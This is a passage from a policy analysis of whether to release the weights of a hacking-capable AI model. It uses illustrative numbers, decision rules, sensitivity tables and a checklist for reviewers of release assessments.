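- the views of advisers who disagreed, in their own words
- the date of the next review, and the results that would change its mind.

The developer should also record forecasts for the options it rejects. It might give a 60% chance that Infrawatch will find attack frameworks on more than 12,000 machines by March if the developer releases the weights, and a 50% chance if it withholds them. The developer can score only the forecast for the option it chooses, but the gap between the two shows how much difference it expected the release to make. If the gap is large, it can't later argue that its choice didn't matter without contradicting its own forecasts.

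Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the count passes 12,000 after a 60% forecast, the score is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

A single result is weak evidence of the quality of a decision, since an event correctly given a 10% chance still happens one time in ten. Twenty independent forecasts of 10% are more informative. If they are right, about two of the events should happen, and the chance of six or more is about 1%. Few developers make twenty important releases, so developers would need to pool their records, perhaps through a government institute that already tests their models.

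Some details would help attackers or competitors if published, so the developer can give the full record to an outside auditor and publish a digital fingerprint of it, as Anthropic does with the software flaws it finds. The developer should also arrange the measurements before the release. Decoy servers started afterwards can't show what attacks looked like before, and a customer survey is much more useful if the developer asks customers which model they would use instead while they still have a choice.

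## A comparison of three release options worked through with numbers

Suppose a developer has finished a model that is unusually good at hacking. The developer already sells API access and must decide what to do with the weights over the next 24 months. It can publish them now, publish them after three months, or offer only API access throughout. All the inputs below are invented for illustration.

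| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Harm that public weights add (h) | 12 units a month |
| Benefit that public weights add (b) | 8 units a month |
| Effect of a head start | Each month without public weights cuts later harm by 0.2 units a month |
| Lasting loss if a rival publishes first | 1.5 units a month from then on |

A unit could be a million dollars of damage or benefit to the public. The head start matters because defenders use API access to repair software before attackers have the weights. The lasting loss is what the public loses if people build their products on a rival's less careful model. It doesn't include the developer's lost sales.

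### The value of each option

Publishing now scores 0, and the other options' scores show how much better or worse they are. If a rival publishes equivalent weights after L months, API access only is worth:

(h − b) × L + (0.2L − 1.5) × (24 − L)

The first part is the net harm avoided before the rival publishes. The second covers the remaining months, when the earlier repairs reduce harm by 0.2L a month but the public loses 1.5.

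If L is 5, the first part is 4 × 5 = 20. After that, the repairs save 1 unit a month but the lasting loss is 1.5 units a month, so the public loses 0.5 units a month for 19 months, or 9.5 in total. API access only is therefore worth 20 − 9.5 = 10.5.

If no rival publishes within three months, the delay avoids 4 × 3 = 12 units of net harm, and the repairs avoid 0.6 units a month for 21 months, or 12.6 units. The total is 24.6 units. If a rival publishes after two months, the delay scores the same as API access only, because the developer's own release in month three adds nothing.

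| When a rival publishes | Publish now | Three-month delay | API access only |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 months | 0 | −16.2 | −16.2 |
| After 5 months | 0 | 24.6 | 10.5 |
| After 7 months | 0 | 24.6 | 26.3 |
| Not within 24 months | 0 | 24.6 | 96 |

API access does as well as publishing now when L is about 3.8 months, and does better than the three-month delay when L is above about 6.8 months. AISI estimated the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months. With these inputs, the delay is the best of the three options for most of that range.

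### Expected values

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that L is 2 months, a 60% chance that it is 5, and a 20% chance that no rival appears. The expected values are:

API access only: 0.2 × (−16.2) + 0.6 × 10.5 + 0.2 × 96 = 22.3

Three-month delay: 0.2 × (−16.2) + 0.8 × 24.6 = 16.4

API-only access comes out best at 22.3 units, but 19.2 of those units come from the case where no rival appears, which has a one-in-five chance. If that chance were below about 13%, and the difference were added to the chance of the five-month case, the delay would come out best.

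Two years without a substitute may also be too long to expect. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. If the longest possible lag is 12 months instead of 24, API-only access is worth 58.8 in the longest-lag case, and its expected value falls to 14.8. The fixed delay is then slightly better.

### A delay that depends on the rival

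The developer could instead decide at month three, publishing the weights if it knows that a rival is close and keeping them private otherwise. This option scores −16.2 if the rival publishes after two months, 24.6 if the rival would have published after five, and 96 if there is no rival, for an expected value of 30.7.

This conditional delay does as well as API-only access in two cases and better in the other. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) calls an option "weakly dominated" when another option is never worse and sometimes better, as is true of API-only access here. The developer can therefore reject API-only access without agreeing on any probabilities, provided that it will know whether a rival is close.

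The developer needs two months' warning that a rival will publish, which is hard to get. Z.ai announced the release of GLM-5.3's weights only about two weeks ahead, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) records that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model. Suppose the developer's intelligence detects 75% of rivals that are about to publish and gives a false alarm 25% of the time when there is none. The conditional delay is then worth 25.0. It still beats API-only access on average, but it no longer does at least as well in every case, because a false alarm makes the developer publish when it should have waited.

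A developer can also make the length of a delay depend on its safety and security progress. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Dario Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the company's progress in these areas by January. The delay applied to a closed model, but a developer could set a similar condition for publishing weights.

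### What other decision rules recommend

Among the three fixed options, API-only access is also best under minimax regret, which compares each option with the best one in the same situation. The largest regret for API-only access is 16.2, which occurs if a rival publishes after two months. The largest regrets for delaying and for publishing now both occur if no rival appears.

| Option | Expected value | Worst result | Largest regret |
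|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| Three-month delay | 16.4 | −16.2 | 71.4 |
| API access only | 22.3 | −16.2 | 16.2 |
| Conditional delay, with perfect warning | 30.7 | −16.2 | 16.2 |

Another rule, maximin, selects the option with the best worst result, which here is publishing now, even though that is the only irreversible step. The other options have their worst result if a rival publishes after two months, when waiting leaves the public 16.2 units worse off than publishing now would have. Maximin compares only each option's worst result, so the 96 units that API access only would save if no rival appeared don't affect the choice. *Structural models for policy-making* (2021) gives another example in which maximin and minimax regret lead to different policies from the same uncertain inputs.

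### Changing one input at a time

If h is 6 instead of 12, public weights do more good than harm each month. At L = 5, the value of API-only access falls from 10.5 to −19.5. With the same probabilities as before, API-only access has an expected value of −26.9, the three-month delay has one of −0.4, and publishing now is narrowly the best option.

The developer can also calculate how much each input would have to change, with the others held fixed, for API-only access to be no better than publishing the weights now.

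| Input | Value in the example | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per month (h) | 12 | 9.9 |
| Benefit per month (b) | 8 | 10.1 |
| Replacement lag (L) | 5 months | 3.8 months |
| Lasting loss per month | 1.5 | 2.05 |
| Harm cut per month of head start | 0.2 | 0.09 |

The result is most sensitive to h, since lowering h by less than a fifth is enough to change it. The head start matters less, because API-only access would still rank first if the head start's effect were halved.

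People who know the field disagree about h by far more than a fifth. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos replies that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. For a model like this one, h may be well below b if Delangue is right, or well above it if Papadatos is.

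When h is 12, the lasting loss causes every negative score for API access only. Without it, API access only would be worth 16.8 at L = 2 and 39 at L = 5. The calculation also makes the loss implausibly abrupt. If a rival publishes at month five, a developer that publishes the day before scores about 39, while one that publishes the day after scores 10.5.

The loss may also fade, as Llama's lead among open models did. If the loss shrinks by a fifth every three months, a rival that publishes after two months causes a loss of about 17 units instead of 33, and API access does only about as well as publishing now. A developer that assumes the loss is permanent may therefore overestimate the benefit of publishing early.

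The time horizon matters less for the ranking. Over 12 months, API-only access has an expected value of 18.9 and the delay 13.3. Over 36 months, the figures are 25.6 and 19.6.

### Different lags for attackers and defenders

The calculation uses the same lag for everyone, but Commey argues that withholding may delay some people much longer than others. A state agency might steal the weights, buy resold access or distil the model, while a small hospital can do none of these. Amateur attackers may also have few alternatives, so they would gain a lot from publication.

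Suppose a rival publishes an equivalent model after five months, but attackers responsible for half the harm get one privately after two months. Defenders have less time to prepare against those attackers, while honest users still wait five months. The result for API-only access falls from 10.5 to −12.6.

A rival's open model may also supply less of the harm than of the benefit. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If a rival's open model supplies all the benefit after five months but only half the harm, withholding avoids another 6 units of harm a month for 19 months. This raises the total for API-only access from 10.5 to 124.5, unless attackers can easily train the missing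 skill back into the rival's model.

These two changes affect the result more than any change in the previous table except a large change in h. A developer should therefore estimate separately how soon attackers will get the dangerous ability and how soon honest users will get the useful ones.

### Which inputs anyone can measure

The lag is the easiest input to measure, at least for hacking, because testers can compare open and closed models directly. They still have to predict whether a rival will publish.

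Part of b is measurable too. For hacking tasks that both Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 completed every time, AISI estimated a cost of $15.17 per task with Opus and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. But attackers save the same money, so a lower price adds to h as well as b. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) adds that open weights replace API fees with spending on computers, engineers and checking. A cheap model can cost more overall if people have to sort through more of its mistakes, so a fair comparison uses the total cost of doing the same work equally well.

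Analysts know much less about h. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much more risk open-weight models create than closed ones. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends giving each part of a harm estimate a most likely value and a range, then simulating many combinations to get a range for the total. The resulting range shows the uncertainty, but the method can't correct for experts who are all wrong in the same direction.

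A developer can partly measure the effect of a head start by counting how many repairs users have installed. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the race between attackers and defenders as a game played in weekly rounds, and uses an industry figure of about 63 days for the average time companies take to fix a flaw. At that speed, many repairs started in the last two months of a three-month delay would be unfinished when it ended, so a constant gain of 0.2 per month is probably too high for short delays.

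In the game, defenders must find a flaw, build a repair, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while attackers need only find the flaw and build an exploit. Giving both sides a better model at the same time leads to more attacks and barely helps defenders. For the move from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues found that the best policy gave defenders the new model 24 weeks early. With one flaw in the game instead of two, the typical best head start was 12 weeks.

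That large change is a reason not to rely on either number. Five AI-simulated experts supplied the estimates of what each model could do, and Landolt and colleagues chose the penalty for delay themselves because they had no public data for it. They also left out competing laboratories, so their analysis assumes that no rival ends the head start early. Their work supports giving defenders a head start, but it doesn't show that three months is too short or that five is enough.

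Nobody has measured the lasting loss well. Counts of downloads and adapted versions show how many people build on a rival's model, but not how much worse off the public is as a result.

### How the choice of ranges affects the winner

Commey's more detailed simulation shows how easily an analyst's assumptions can determine the result. It compares controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with few restrictions. Commey presents the inputs as illustrative and tests 2,048 combinations of thirteen of them.

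Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of the combinations, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publication with few restrictions in 6.8%. Controlled access was best in only 7.7% of combinations when Commey narrowed the range of each input, and in 32.3% when Commey widened the ranges. These percentages are shares of the simulated combinations, not probabilities that a policy is right. A developer could get almost any headline result it wanted by choosing the ranges, so it should justify them before running the simulation.

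Commey also gives a formula for the chance that defenders deploy protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. With the illustrative inputs, defenders take about five months on average to deploy protection, and adversaries take about a year to find a substitute. A typical defender with a three-month head start then has only a 42% chance of being protected in time. Speeding up repairs could therefore help more than adding a month to the delay.

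### What the calculation leaves out

Rare catastrophes could outweigh everything else. Suppose one would do 10,000 units of harm. At L = 2, the score for API access only is −16.2, but that option would break even if two fewer months of public weights reduced the chance of the catastrophe by 0.16 percentage points, or about one in 600. No test of a model can establish a difference that small. A fair assessment should also include the rare dangers of closed access, such as a government seizing control of a system that everyone depends on.

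Accidents may also grow over time, but the calculation keeps h constant. Tse and colleagues point out that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. They also warn that if many products use the same open model, one flaw can make them all fail at once.

A total in units doesn't show who gains and who loses. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, communities in low-resource regions risk being excluded from AI's benefits without open weights. If such communities receive half of b and the developer counts their gains double, b rises to 12, and the result for API access only at L = 5 falls from 10.5 to −9.5. But a developer that counts these communities' gains double must also count their harm double. If they suffer half the harm, h rises to 18 and the result becomes 20.5.

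Finally, the calculation assumes that rivals ignore the developer's plans. If the developer announces a three-month delay, a rival that would have published in month five may hurry to publish first. A 25% chance that such a rival moves its release to month two lowers the expected value of the delay from 16.4 to 10.3. At about 67%, the delay is no better than publishing now. The conditional delay could also start a race if two developers adopt it and each treats the other's preparations as a signal to publish.

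### Checks for a reviewer

Anyone reviewing a real assessment should first find out what the developer has allowed them to judge. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method for testing how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss, but did not evaluate whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine.

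METR asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as highly dangerous. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to a confidential draft, though it says its conclusions did not change. The review improved OpenAI's tests, but the public couldn't learn from it whether the release was a good idea.

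A reviewer with a wider remit should check the following.

- Did the developer leave out a workable option, such as a delay with a condition for ending it?
- Do h and b use the same baseline? Ding and Anderson report that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, so the developer should not count harm that existing open models already make possible.
- Is the lag specific to the dangerous ability, and does the developer estimate it separately for attackers and honest users?
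- How much of the result comes from the case in which no rival appears, and what evidence supports its probability?
- Does the lasting loss measure harm to the public, or has the developer included its own lost sales? Does the loss fade?
- Does the head start depend on repairs that users have installed, or only on months elapsed and flaws found?
- Did the developer choose its ranges and danger thresholds before it saw the results, and can the reviewer see them?
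- Does the recommendation survive when the reviewer changes each input, and then changes several together in the direction that hurts it most?
- Who gains and who is harmed, and did the developer weight them consistently?
- What would make the developer reconsider? Commey suggests new foreign weights, a large fall in running costs, evidence that people are removing safeguards, and promised protections that nobody has deployed.

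The reviewer should also rebuild the calculation from the written inputs without using the developer's spreadsheet. If the answer differs, the developer has either made a mistake or left out an assumption.
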